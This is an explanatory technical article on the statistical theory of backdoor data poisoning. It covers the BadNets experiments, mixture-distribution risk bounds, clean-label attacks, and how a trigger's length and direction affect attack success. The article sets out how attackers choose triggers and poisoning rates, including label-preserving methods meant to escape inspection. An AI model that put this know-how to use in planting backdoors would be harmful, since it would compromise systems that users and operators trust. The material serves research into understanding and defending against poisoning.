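# The statistical theory of backdoors: how classifiers and generative models learn and keep triggers from poisoned data

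## What is a backdoor, and how is poisoned training data described statistically?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in a picture or a rare word in a sentence. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so people who test it on ordinary inputs see ordinary results. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model itself by altering some of its training examples, which is called data poisoning.

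The statistical account of backdoors starts from the fact that a poisoned training set is still a random sample, but from a different probability distribution than the learner intended.

### The BadNets experiments

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, an easy benchmark of small greyscale images. Trained on unaltered data, the network read 99.5% of the digits correctly. To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies false labels. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the same network again. They had checked that this corner is dark in the original images, so no unaltered digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

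They did this 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a false label. On unaltered images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the ordinary network's, and in some runs it was slightly below. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoored network gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time. Gu and his co-authors measured both figures on images kept out of training, which shows that the network had learned a rule about the pixel that it could apply to new images.

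The same group then poisoned a detector of American road signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With a yellow square as the sticker, the detector misclassified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary detector. The group also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy can understate the damage to a single class. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on unaltered speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

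In these experiments, the attacker is a contractor who trains the network for the user and can change both the data and the training settings. Most of the statistical theory assumes a weaker attacker. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can corrupt only the data.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

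Poisoning can also make a model worse in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) calls this availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs until it is useless. For example, an attacker can ruin a spam filter by feeding it training "spam" stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that it starts to block honest messages. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes how an attacker can instead give the filter a backdoor. The attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark such as an invisible pixel or a special character, and labels it "not spam" in the training data. The filter then lets through most spam that carries the mark, but treats other mail as before.

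Availability poisoning lowers accuracy, so operators can usually detect it from the standard performance figures. A good backdoor does not change those figures. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on a few inputs chosen in advance. A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger, so the attacker must also be able to alter inputs after training. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

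### Triggers and models

A constant trigger adds the same vector η to every input. If x is the input written as a vector of numbers, the triggered input is x + η, and s is the Euclidean length of η. In the one-pixel digit experiment, η is zero everywhere except at the corner pixel. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a fully bright pixel gives s = 1 and a fully bright two-by-two patch gives s = 2.

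The experimenters overwrite pixels rather than add to them. This makes no difference for the digits, because the corner is always dark. But the sticker on a road sign covers pixels that vary from photograph to photograph, and Gu and colleagues scaled it to the size of the sign, so treating the trigger as constant is an idealisation in that case.

An attacker computes an input-specific trigger separately for each input. One method warps each picture slightly. Another uses a neural network to hide a short string in each picture as faint noise, which differs from one picture to the next. Manoj and Blum define a trigger as any function that turns inputs into inputs, which covers input-specific triggers and includes adding a fixed η as a special case. They also require that the trigger leave the true label unchanged, just as a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign.

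The models are either discriminative or generative. A discriminative model sorts inputs into classes, which the theory treats as estimating the probability of each label given the input. A generative model produces an output such as an image or a translated sentence, and has to learn the whole distribution of possible outputs for a given input.

### The poisoned distribution

Write p for the distribution of clean data, that is, of pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output. Write q for the distribution of backdoor data. To draw from q, one draws a pair from p, adds the trigger to the input and replaces the output with the attacker's. The learner wants examples from p but gets examples from a mixture m of the two:

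m = (1 − ρ) p + ρ q

Here ρ is the poisoning fraction. In Wang and colleagues' version, each of the n training examples is poisoned independently with probability ρ, so the number k of poisoned examples varies around ρn. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 1%, k is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the attacker adds altered copies, as in the digit experiment, n has to include them, so adding 1,000 copies to 9,000 clean images gives ρ = 10%.

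The same formula can describe very small attacks. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, use it with ρ = 1/n for an attacker who contributes a single example. The formula fits this case less closely, because the attacker always plants exactly one poisoned example, while poisoning each example independently with probability 1/n would leave the training set with none about 37% of the time.

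Learning theory usually assumes that a model is trained and tested on the same distribution. Poisoning breaks this assumption because the model trains on m, while the user tests it on p and the attacker tests it on inputs from q.

### Risk and the attacker's two aims

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, for instance 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution of inputs, so the risk depends on both the distribution and which answers count as right.

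The right answer may be uncertain. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and write p(1 | x) for the probability that a clean example with input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when this probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. No other rule makes fewer errors, but it still makes some. If p(1 | x) is 0.8 for some smudged image, the Bayes classifier is wrong about one such image in five. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the model's estimated probability with p(1 | x) and average the discrepancy over inputs and possible training sets. A risk of zero in their sense means that the model matches the best possible predictor, which may still make mistakes.

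Clean risk is the risk on inputs from p, measured against the correct outputs. Backdoor risk is the risk on inputs from q, measured against the attacker's output. The attacker wants low clean risk so that the user doesn't reject the model, and low backdoor risk so that the trigger works.

Testing a model on held-out clean data estimates only its clean risk. Testing on more clean data makes that estimate more precise but does not measure the risk on inputs that contain the trigger, which is why ordinary validation missed the backdoors in the digit and road-sign networks.

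Instead of backdoor risk, experimenters usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Manoj and Blum count only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. This convention is safer because, with ten equally common digits and one target label, a perfect model with no backdoor would otherwise score 10% by classifying the target digit correctly.

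### The best predictor for poisoned data

What would an ideal learner make of a sample from m? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Split each joint distribution into the density of the input and the distribution of the output given that input:

m(x, y) = (1 − ρ) p(x) p(y | x) + ρ q(x) q(y | x)

Summing over all outputs y gives the density of inputs in the poisoned data:

m(x) = (1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)

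Divide the upper line by the lower one, and the result is the distribution of outputs given the input x:

m(y | x) = (1 − π(x)) p(y | x) + π(x) q(y | x), where π(x) = ρ q(x) / m(x)

By Bayes's rule, π(x) is the probability that an example was poisoned, given that its input is x. The best predictor for poisoned data is a weighted average of the clean answer and the attacker's answer, with weight π(x) on the attacker's answer. This identity holds even if the trigger varies or the labels are correct, because a different kind of attack changes only the form of q.

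For two labels, with 0 as the attacker's target, the formula simplifies to m(1 | x) = (1 − π(x)) p(1 | x), which Wang and colleagues use in their proofs. The poisoned predictor differs from the clean one by π(x) p(1 | x) and from the attacker's target by (1 − π(x)) p(1 | x). So an attack works well when π(x) is close to 0 on clean inputs and close to 1 on triggered ones. Wang and colleagues use these differences to bound clean and backdoor risk, and extend the argument to generative models.

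In the digit experiment, the two conditions hold exactly because every poisoned image has a bright corner pixel and no clean image does. Therefore p(x) = 0 and π(x) = 1 for every triggered image, and π(x) = 0 for every clean image. For any ρ above zero, the best predictor for the poisoned data classifies clean digits as before and gives every triggered digit the attacker's label.

Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, it helps to write the weight as odds:

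π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = ρ / (1 − ρ) × q(x) / p(x)

With ρ = 1%, an input must be 99 times as likely among backdoor data as among clean data for π(x) to reach 50%, and 9,801 times as likely for it to reach 99%. Suppose the trigger is a word that also appears in one clean sentence in a thousand, and the learner uses only the word's presence or absence. At ρ = 1%, π is then about 0.91 for any sentence containing the word, so the best predictor strongly favours the attacker's output on all such sentences, including the clean ones. This raises average clean risk only slightly, because so few clean sentences contain the word.

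A classifier that must output a single label changes its answer abruptly when π(x) crosses a threshold. For an input that is certainly of class 1 in clean data, the label flips to the attacker's once π(x) exceeds one half. If the clean probability of class 1 is only 0.6, the threshold falls to one sixth, so inputs near the boundary between classes are the easiest to flip. A generative model that matched m(y | x) would have no threshold. It would draw from the attacker's distribution with probability π(x), or about 30% of the time at an input with π(x) = 0.3.

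On this account, a backdoored model has generalised well, because it learned from a sample of m and came close to the best predictor for m, which is all that learning theory requires. Manoj and Blum point out that such a model has low error on both the poisoned training set and fresh clean data, and they speak of "learning two classifiers in one". The fault is in the distribution, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones from the same source.

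The identity describes the predictor an ideal learner would find, but real learners have finite samples. For the digits, the ideal prediction on triggered images is the same at every ρ above zero. Yet Gu and colleagues found that as the share of poisoned images increased, error fell on triggered images and rose on clean ones. The poisoning fraction evidently affects how well a network learns each part of the mixture, even when it doesn't change the ideal prediction.

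A larger gap is that the mixture alone cannot explain the single-example attack, which also depends on how the learner extrapolates. In that attack, q puts all its weight on one input, so the best predictor for the poisoned data can differ from the clean one only at that input. But Peinemann and colleagues trigger their backdoor by adding a multiple of the poisoned input to an ordinary one, and the sum will almost never equal the poisoned input. Their attack works because a linear model extends what it learns at one point along a whole direction of the input space, and they prove a similar result for some multi-layer networks under further assumptions.

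## When does a classifier learn the trigger without losing accuracy on clean data?

The best predictor for a poisoned distribution can be accurate on clean inputs and still give triggered inputs the attacker's label, as it does when the trigger is a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in clean images. A trained model can do worse for two reasons. It learns from only n examples, so it only approximates the best predictor. And if some triggered inputs look like clean ones, the best predictor is itself a compromise between the correct answer and the attacker's. Wang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on clean risk and backdoor risk that account for both effects and hold at any sample size.

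The bounds cover two classes, with 0 as the attacker's target, and any learning algorithm that estimates the probability of label 1.

### What the theory assumes

The conclusion that a longer trigger overlaps less with clean data relies on a condition: within each class, the density of clean inputs must not rise as one moves in a straight line away from the class mean. Gaussian distributions meet this condition. A class made up of separate clusters may not, but Wang and colleagues need the condition only far from the mean, and their proof of the upper bounds does not use it.

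The other assumption is that when the prediction or the target changes by an amount d, the loss changes by at most C·dᵃ, for some constant C and some exponent a between 0 and 1. Absolute error (C = 1) and squared error (C = 2) both satisfy this with a = 1. For the lower bounds, the loss must also grow at least as fast as some power of the difference between the prediction and the target.

The zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, does not meet the condition, because a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the predicted label. The theory covers this loss indirectly: as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, the classifier's error rate approaches that of the Bayes classifier.

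### The upper bounds

R_p is the clean risk, R_q is the backdoor risk, and R_m is the learner's risk on the poisoned distribution m. R_m measures the average discrepancy between the trained model and the best predictor m(1 | x) on inputs drawn from m. This is ordinary learning error, and for many standard algorithms it goes to zero as n grows.

The overlap enters through a tail probability. Take a clean input and measure how far it lies from its class mean along the direction of the trigger. Let T(r) be the probability that this distance is at least r, for whichever class has the larger probability. For losses with a = 1, the bounds are:

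R_p ≤ (R_m + C·T(s/4)) / (1 − ρ)

R_q ≤ (R_m + C·T(s/4)) / ρ

For a smaller a, the overlap term C·T(s/4)/(1 − ρ) becomes C·[T(s/4)/(1 − ρ)]ᵃ, and similarly with ρ in the bound on R_q.

The proof first bounds the model's discrepancy from the right answer in each risk by the sum of two terms. The first term, the model's discrepancy from m(1 | x), is learning error. The second, the discrepancy between m(1 | x) and the right answer, is a bias that would remain even with unlimited data, as long as ρ and the trigger stay the same.

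R_m averages over inputs from m, so we need to convert the learning error into averages over p and q. Since m(x) = (1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x), the density m(x) is at least (1 − ρ) p(x) and at least ρ q(x). The average learning error over p is therefore at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the average over m, and the average over q is at most 1/ρ times the average over m. Suppose ρ is 1% and the average learning error over m is 0.002. If all of that error falls on triggered inputs, the average is 0.2 on triggered inputs and zero on clean inputs, so the two worst cases cannot happen together.

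The bias comes from the overlap between p and q. As the previous section showed, the best predictor for the poisoned data differs from the clean one by π(x) p(1 | x) and from the attacker's target by (1 − π(x)) p(1 | x). Averaging the first over clean inputs and the second over triggered ones gives the same integral with different weights:

V = ∫ p(1 | x) p(x) q(x) / m(x) dx

average bias on clean inputs = ρV

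average bias on triggered inputs = (1 − ρ)V

At ρ = 0.2, a given overlap therefore harms the attacker four times as much as it harms the user. It harms the attacker more whenever ρ is below 0.5.

To bound V, Wang and colleagues split the input space into points within s/2 of the class 1 mean, measured along the trigger, and points farther away. Clean inputs from class 1 rarely fall in the far region. Triggered inputs rarely fall in the near region, because the trigger moves them by s, so any that land there must have started more than s/2 from the mean on the other side. So in each region at least one of the two groups is rare, and the tail probability bounds how often that group falls there.

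The bound has s/4 instead of s/2 because the proof allows the class means to differ by up to s/4 along the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues state this condition as s ≥ 4 cos(θ)·D, where D is the distance between the class means and θ is the angle between the trigger and the line from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1. Their proof requires |cos(θ)| instead of cos(θ). Any trigger with θ above 90° meets the stated condition because its cosine is negative, but the proof does not cover all such triggers.

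### The lower bounds

An upper bound cannot show that an attack must fail. For that, Wang and colleagues prove lower bounds, which for absolute error take this form:

R_p ≥ ρ·C₁·g − C₂·R_m

R_q ≥ (1 − ρ)·C₁·g − C₂·R_m

Here g is the lowest density of clean class-1 inputs within a fixed distance of the point found by subtracting the trigger η from the class mean. When the attacker adds η to an input at that point, it lands exactly on the class mean. If clean data are common near that point, some triggered inputs look like typical members of class 1, and no predictor can give both the correct label to the clean inputs and the attacker's label to the triggered ones.

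The lower bounds subtract the learning error because a trained model might differ from the best poisoned predictor in a way that happens to lower its risk. With squared error, the subtracted term contains the square root of R_m, so a learning error of 0.0001 enters as 0.01, while the overlap term shrinks to ρ²g² or (1 − ρ)²g². For small samples, the right-hand side can easily be negative, and it then places no constraint on the risk. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the clean distribution, and Wang and colleagues do not calculate them. The bounds are useful mainly for large n, when R_m is close to zero and the overlap term dominates.

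### An example with two Gaussian classes

Wang and colleagues' simulation uses two equally common classes, with class 1 centred at (−3, 0) and class 0 at (3, 0). Within each class, the horizontal coordinate has variance 3 and the vertical coordinate has variance σ² = 1/2. The poisoning fraction is 0.2. If the trigger moves every input straight up by s, the horizontal coordinate carries all the information about the class, and the vertical coordinate carries all the information about the trigger.

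Consider the centre of the triggered class-1 inputs, at (−3, s). Clean inputs from class 1 are rarer there than at their own mean by a factor of exp(−s²/2σ²). The weight that the best poisoned predictor leaves on the clean answer is:

1 − π = (1 − ρ) exp(−s²/2σ²) / [(1 − ρ) exp(−s²/2σ²) + ρ]

Class 0 supplies only about 0.25% of clean inputs at this horizontal position, so one can ignore it and read 1 − π as the probability of label 1. At s = 1 this probability is about 0.60, so a classifier that picks the likelier label still gives the original class. At s = 2 it is 0.07, and the attacker's label wins easily. The switch comes where the two terms in the denominator are equal:

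s = σ √(2 ln((1 − ρ)/ρ))

With these numbers, s is about 1.18. If ρ were 1%, the switch would come at about 2.14. A shorter trigger can work when more of the data is poisoned, but the required length falls slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm of the poisoned fraction.

Results at the centre favour the attacker, since half of all triggered inputs lie below it, closer to the clean data. The following table therefore gives averages over all inputs, using the formulas above for absolute error and a learner with no learning error (R_m = 0). The last two columns give the upper bounds for the same case.

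| Trigger length s | Average bias, triggered inputs | Average bias, clean inputs | Upper bound, triggered inputs | Upper bound, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.00008 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The absolute error between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound on backdoor risk is uninformative until the trigger is quite long. At s = 5, the bound is still more than a thousand times the true risk.

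Most of the slack in the theorem's general bound comes from replacing s/2 with s/4. In this example, the class means do not differ along the trigger, so the same proof works with s/2. The bound for triggered inputs at s = 5 then drops from 0.39 to 0.002, which is about seven times the true value.

### Testing the theory on simulated data and digits

Wang and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 training examples, about 20 of them poisoned. They tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1: 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. They used kernel smoothing, which predicts a label probability by averaging the training labels, with more weight on nearby points. They chose how quickly the weight fell off with distance by cross-validation. They counted wrong labels on 1,000 test inputs and repeated everything 20 times.

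Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, as the theory predicts. The error on triggered inputs varied greatly with the angle and was lowest at 90°. The error on clean inputs was fairly stable but rose at small angles, because there the trigger moves class-0 inputs toward class 1. At 0° and length 5, for example, it moves them from (3, 0) to (−2, 0), almost on top of class 1. The training set then contains many examples labeled 0 among the class-1 examples, and the classifier has to misclassify one group or the other.

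The trends agree with the theory, but the simulation is a weak test of the bounds. The class means are 6 apart, so the condition for the upper bounds requires a trigger length of at least 24 at 0° and about 17 at 45°. None of the triggers was nearly that long. The proof needs an absolute value in this condition, which makes the same lengths necessary at 180° and 135°, so 90° is the only simulated angle that the upper bounds cover. Clean data vary least in that direction, and a trigger in that direction also moves neither class towards the other, so the simulation cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

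An experiment on MNIST digits shows the factors 1/ρ and 1/(1 − ρ) more clearly. Wang and colleagues overwrote a two-by-two patch in the bottom right corner with very dark grey and varied the poisoning fraction from 0.1% to 99%. The corner is black in clean images, so the best predictor is again the same at every fraction, and any difference in accuracy must come from imperfect learning.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the model gave the attacker's label to 41% of triggered images. This rose to 92% with 1% poisoned and 98% with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98% even when half the data were poisoned, but fell to 94% with 90% poisoned and 42% with 99% poisoned. Both ends of the range fit the general pattern that the model does badly on whichever part of the mixture is rare in the training data.

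The model learned the trigger from a small share of the data better than it learned the clean task from an equally small share, though the bounds treat the two cases symmetrically. When triggered images made up 1% of the data, the model classified 92% of them as the attacker wished. When clean images made up 1%, it classified only 42% of them correctly. Spotting a patch is easier than telling ten digits apart, but the bounds don't account for how hard each task is. They use one learning error for the whole mixture and assume that all of it might fall on the smaller part. At ρ = 5%, the model's error rate on the mixture was about 2%, so dividing by ρ gives a ceiling of 40% for triggered images, compared with a measured error of 2%.

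### What "successful" means in the theorems

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as n grows, both clean risk and backdoor risk stay within some fixed multiple of a clean-trained model's risk on clean inputs. They also assume that R_m shrinks at the same rate as the clean-trained model's risk, because the best predictors for the clean and the poisoned data usually belong to the same class of smooth functions, and the rate depends on the class.

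Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant may be very large, in which case the definition places no meaningful limit on backdoor risk. For example, with ρ fixed at 1% and no overlap, the theorem allows R_q to be as large as 100 R_m. If R_m were 0.5%, the theorem would guarantee only that the risk on triggered inputs is at most 50%, but the attack would still count as successful because 100 is a constant. With a single poisoned example, the factor grows to n, so the bound gives almost no guarantee.

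The definition can also be too strict. In the Gaussian example with s = 5, the overlap leaves an average error of 0.0003 on triggered inputs, which is negligible for an attacker. But this error persists as n increases, while the risk of the clean model falls towards zero. The ratio between them eventually exceeds any constant, so the attack counts as unsuccessful. For an attack on Gaussian data to meet the definition, the trigger must lengthen slowly as n increases.

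A poisoned predictor can also be harder to learn than the clean one even if both have the same rate, because a short trigger may force the best poisoned predictor to change from one answer to the other over a small distance. The rates can be very slow, too. For functions of d variables whose slope is bounded, Wang and colleagues quote a typical rate of n^(−2/(d+2)) for squared error. At this rate, four times the data halves the risk when there are two variables, but a thousand times the data would lower it by less than 2% for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Neural networks do much better on images than this general rate suggests, and Wang and colleagues allow x to stand for a network's internal features, which may have far fewer dimensions. Still, the definition describes how an attack behaves as n goes to infinity, so it does not predict an attack success rate for a particular training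 set.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

So far the attacker could use false labels, but a person checking the training data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for this case that cover neural networks with any number of classes and allow the trigger to differ between inputs.

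This case is harder because the training examples cover only part of the attacker's rule. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label triggered cats "plane". The poisoned examples are all triggered planes labelled "plane", and the training set contains no triggered cats. A network could therefore fit every training example and still classify a triggered cat as a cat.

Wang and colleagues suggest in an appendix that their method extends to attacks that keep the correct labels, because one can still write down the best predictor for the poisoned data, but they don't carry out the analysis. The Gaussian example suggests that these attacks need a longer trigger. If ρ stays at 0.2 but the attacker triggers only class-0 inputs (40% of that class), the best poisoned predictor at s = 2 gives class 1 a probability of about 0.95 at the centre of the triggered class-1 inputs, compared with 0.07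 when the attacker relabels. The prediction there switches to class 0 at a trigger length of about 2.6 instead of 1.18. The nearest poisoned examples are on the far side of the gap between the classes, so the trigger has to be longer before they outweigh the clean data. If the trigger is a bright pixel that never occurs in clean images, triggered cats have zero density under the poisoned distribution. The best predictor is then undefined on them, and the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates.

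For clean accuracy, Yu and colleagues need no condition on the trigger. Write a for the share of the target class that the attacker poisons. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes, poisoning 1% of all images means a = 10%. With high probability, every network of a given width and depth satisfies:

clean error ≤ (4 − 2a)/(1 − a) × error on the poisoned training set + terms that shrink as n grows

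Wang and colleagues could treat the poisoned examples as independent draws from the mixture m. In Yu and colleagues' setting, the attacker poisons an exact share of one class, so the examples are not independent draws from any single distribution. Yu and colleagues therefore find a subset of the training set that behaves like an independent clean sample and apply a standard bound to it. Their factor is 2 + 2/(1 − a), where the first term is for the other classes and the second is for the unpoisoned members of the target class. The 2 in each term allows for a sample with only half as many examples of a class as expected.

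That safety margin makes the bound loose. The factor is 4 even when a = 0, compared with 1 in the standard bound for clean data, and it rises to 4.2 at a = 10% and 6 at a = 50%. The remaining terms are even larger for realistic networks. One of them grows with width times depth. For a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, that term is about 14 before an unspecified constant is applied, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound still shows that, for a network of fixed size and enough data, a low training error on the poisoned set implies a low error on clean data.

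Their bound on the backdoor has the factor 1/a, much as Wang and colleagues' has 1/ρ. It multiplies the cross-entropy on the poisoned training set, a loss that is small only if the network gives each training label a high probability. The bound also needs three conditions, which compare the poisoned network with a reference network trained on clean data:

- The trigger must hide the target class from the reference network, so that it gives triggered planes a low probability of being planes.
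- The triggers for different classes must resemble one another. A constant trigger meets this condition exactly.
- The difference between the two networks' outputs must be about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger added to an input.

The proof combines these conditions. The poisoned network has fitted its training data, so it gives triggered planes a high probability of being planes. The reference network does not, so the difference between the two networks' outputs is large on triggered planes. By the third condition, the difference is also large on the trigger alone. Triggers for cats resemble triggers for planes, so the difference is large on those too. By the third condition again, it remains large when the trigger is added to a cat, so the poisoned network classifies the triggered cat as a plane.

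The result depends heavily on the third condition, which is partly an assumption about what the network has learned. It requires the poisoned network to treat the trigger as a separate signal that works on any background, which is close to the conclusion itself. Yu and colleagues show that the condition can hold when the trigger makes poisoned examples linearly separable from the rest, so a very simple rule can pick them out. They acknowledge that the conditions are complicated and that the bounds leave out the training process.

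They also tested whether triggers that meet the conditions work better. In CIFAR-10 they poisoned 1% of the images and changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. A trigger designed only to mislead a clean network had an attack success rate of 22%, and one designed only to be linearly separable had 30%. A trigger with both properties reached 93%, and accuracy on clean images was 91%, compared with 93% for an unpoisoned network. A fixed pattern of random noise reached 12%, slightly above the 10% expected from a classifier with no backdoor.

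When Yu and colleagues doubled the permitted change to 32/255, the same kind of fixed random pattern succeeded 99% of the time. By their measures, it now misled a clean network more and was easier to separate, as the theory requires. At this size, the trigger designed only to mislead a clean network succeeded 80% of the time, even though it varied widely from image to image. The proof relies on the similarity condition, but an attack can succeed without meeting it well.

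## How do the direction and size of a trigger affect what is learned?

A constant trigger η has a length s and a direction, and both determine how much triggered inputs overlap with clean ones. A trigger of length 2 may move inputs well away from the clean data in one direction but leave them among ordinary inputs in another. Wang and colleagues use their risk bounds to derive the best direction for the attacker and how long the trigger must be. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) calculate what a linear classifier learns from poisoned data and find that a longer trigger in the training data can weaken the attack.

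### The best direction for Gaussian data

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the inputs along it. Write σ² for the smallest of these variances. The theorem has two parts:

- Among all triggers of length s, a trigger along the direction of lowest variance minimises both clean risk and backdoor risk.
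- In that direction, there are constants c₁ < c₂ such that the attack succeeds if s² ≥ c₂ ln n and fails if s² ≤ c₁ ln n.

Success has its technical meaning here: as n grows, both risks must stay within a fixed multiple of a clean-trained model's risk.

The trigger's size and direction affect the upper bounds through the tail probability T(s/4), where s is the trigger's length. For Gaussian data, this probability depends only on s divided by the standard deviation of the data along the trigger, so halving the standard deviation helps the attacker as much as doubling the length. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the difference between two neighbours varies much less than their sum. A change to the difference therefore stands out more than an equally large change to the sum.

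For the second part, suppose the clean-trained model's risk falls like n^(−γ) for some positive γ. The bound on the overlap falls roughly like exp(−s²/32σ²), so it falls at least as fast as the risk if s² is at least 32γσ² ln n. The required length therefore grows very slowly, as √(ln n). Going from 100 examples to 10,000 multiplies it by only √2.

The constant 32 is larger than necessary. In the earlier simulation with two Gaussian classes, σ² is 1/2, and γ = 1/2 is a typical rate for squared error with two variables. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a required trigger length of 8.6. But clean and triggered inputs meet about halfway between their centres, so the true overlap falls roughly like exp(−s²/8σ²), and a length of about 4.3 would be enough. The constant in the failure half of the theorem is loose too. For squared error, the lower bound should subtract the square root of the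 learning error, but the published proof subtracts the learning error itself. Restoring the square root changes c₁ but not the logarithm.

The claim about direction has a larger gap, because the proof shows that the lowest-variance direction minimises the bounds on the two risks, but it need not minimise the risks themselves. Suppose class 1 is centred at (−3, 0) and class 0 at (3, 0), both with variance 1 horizontally and 1.1 vertically, and ρ is 0.2. According to the theorem, a horizontal trigger is best. But a horizontal trigger of length 6 pointing from class 0 to class 1 shifts the class-0 distribution exactly onto that of class 1. For that half of the triggered inputs, the best predictor for the poisoned data gives the attacker's label a probability of only 20%. With a vertical trigger of the same length, the average probability over all triggered inputs is above 99%.

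The horizontal trigger is too short to meet the length condition in the upper bounds, but Theorem 3 omits that condition. The theorem's recommendation is more reliable for triggers roughly perpendicular to the line between the class means.

### Directions in which clean data do not vary

The less clean data vary along the trigger's direction, the shorter the trigger the attacker needs. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers the extreme case of a degenerate direction, along which clean data do not vary at all. A trigger of any nonzero length succeeds in that direction.

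If all clean inputs have the same coordinate along the trigger's direction, adding even a tiny η moves them to where no clean input falls. The tail probability is then zero, so the overlap term vanishes from both upper bounds, leaving only learning error. If that error shrinks as fast as Wang and colleagues assume, the attack succeeds by their definition.

Triggers can work even when people cannot see them. One proposed explanation is that high-dimensional data such as images often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, so there are many directions in which clean data hardly vary. A small change to an image in one of these directions can be invisible to a person and still separate triggered images from clean ones.

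The theorem holds for triggers of any length only in the limit of unlimited data. If kernel smoothing, for example, averages over distances much longer than the trigger length s, it mixes clean and triggered examples and cannot distinguish them. With more data it can average over shorter distances, which eventually drop below any fixed s. A shorter trigger therefore needs more data, but the theorem does not specify how much.

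### Trigger brightness in image experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger size by varying the pixel value that filled a patch in the lower right corner of images, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255. They used a two-by-two patch for the MNIST digits and a three-by-three patch for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and poisoned 5% of the data. The table gives their results for a ResNet, a common image-recognition network. They call the attack success rate "backdoor accuracy".

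| Pixel value | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Brighter patches gave the attacker better results on both datasets, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the theory. On MNIST, though, the failures at low pixel values must come from learning error rather than from overlap between clean and triggered images. The corner is always black in clean digits, so a patch there points in a degenerate direction, and the two sets of images do not overlap even at pixel value 1, where the patch has a length of only 0.008 with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

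That error is surprisingly large. At pixel value 1, the network was wrong on 18% of clean digits and 28% of triggered ones, or about 18.5% of the mixture. A network that ignored the patch and labeled every digit with its true class would have been wrong on less than 5% of the mixture, because only its labels for triggered images would count as errors. The faint patch therefore left the network worse at both tasks than it needed to be. The bounds take the learning error as given, so they allow for this result but do not predict it.

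On CIFAR-10, the pixel value is a poor measure of the trigger's length because the patch replaces the corner pixels. The corners of most photographs are brighter than 30, so raising the value from 1 to 30 usually brings the patch closer to the original pixels. The attack may improve because a uniform patch of value 30 is rarer in clean photographs than a black one, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

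In a second experiment, on trigger direction, Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. BadNets uses a fixed patch, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend use different triggers in training and at test time to keep poisoned examples close to clean ones inside the network. For each dimension of the data, the group divided the size of the trigger's change by that dimension's standard deviation. WaNet and the two adaptive attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than in others, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this confirms the three attacks' effectiveness compared with BadNets.

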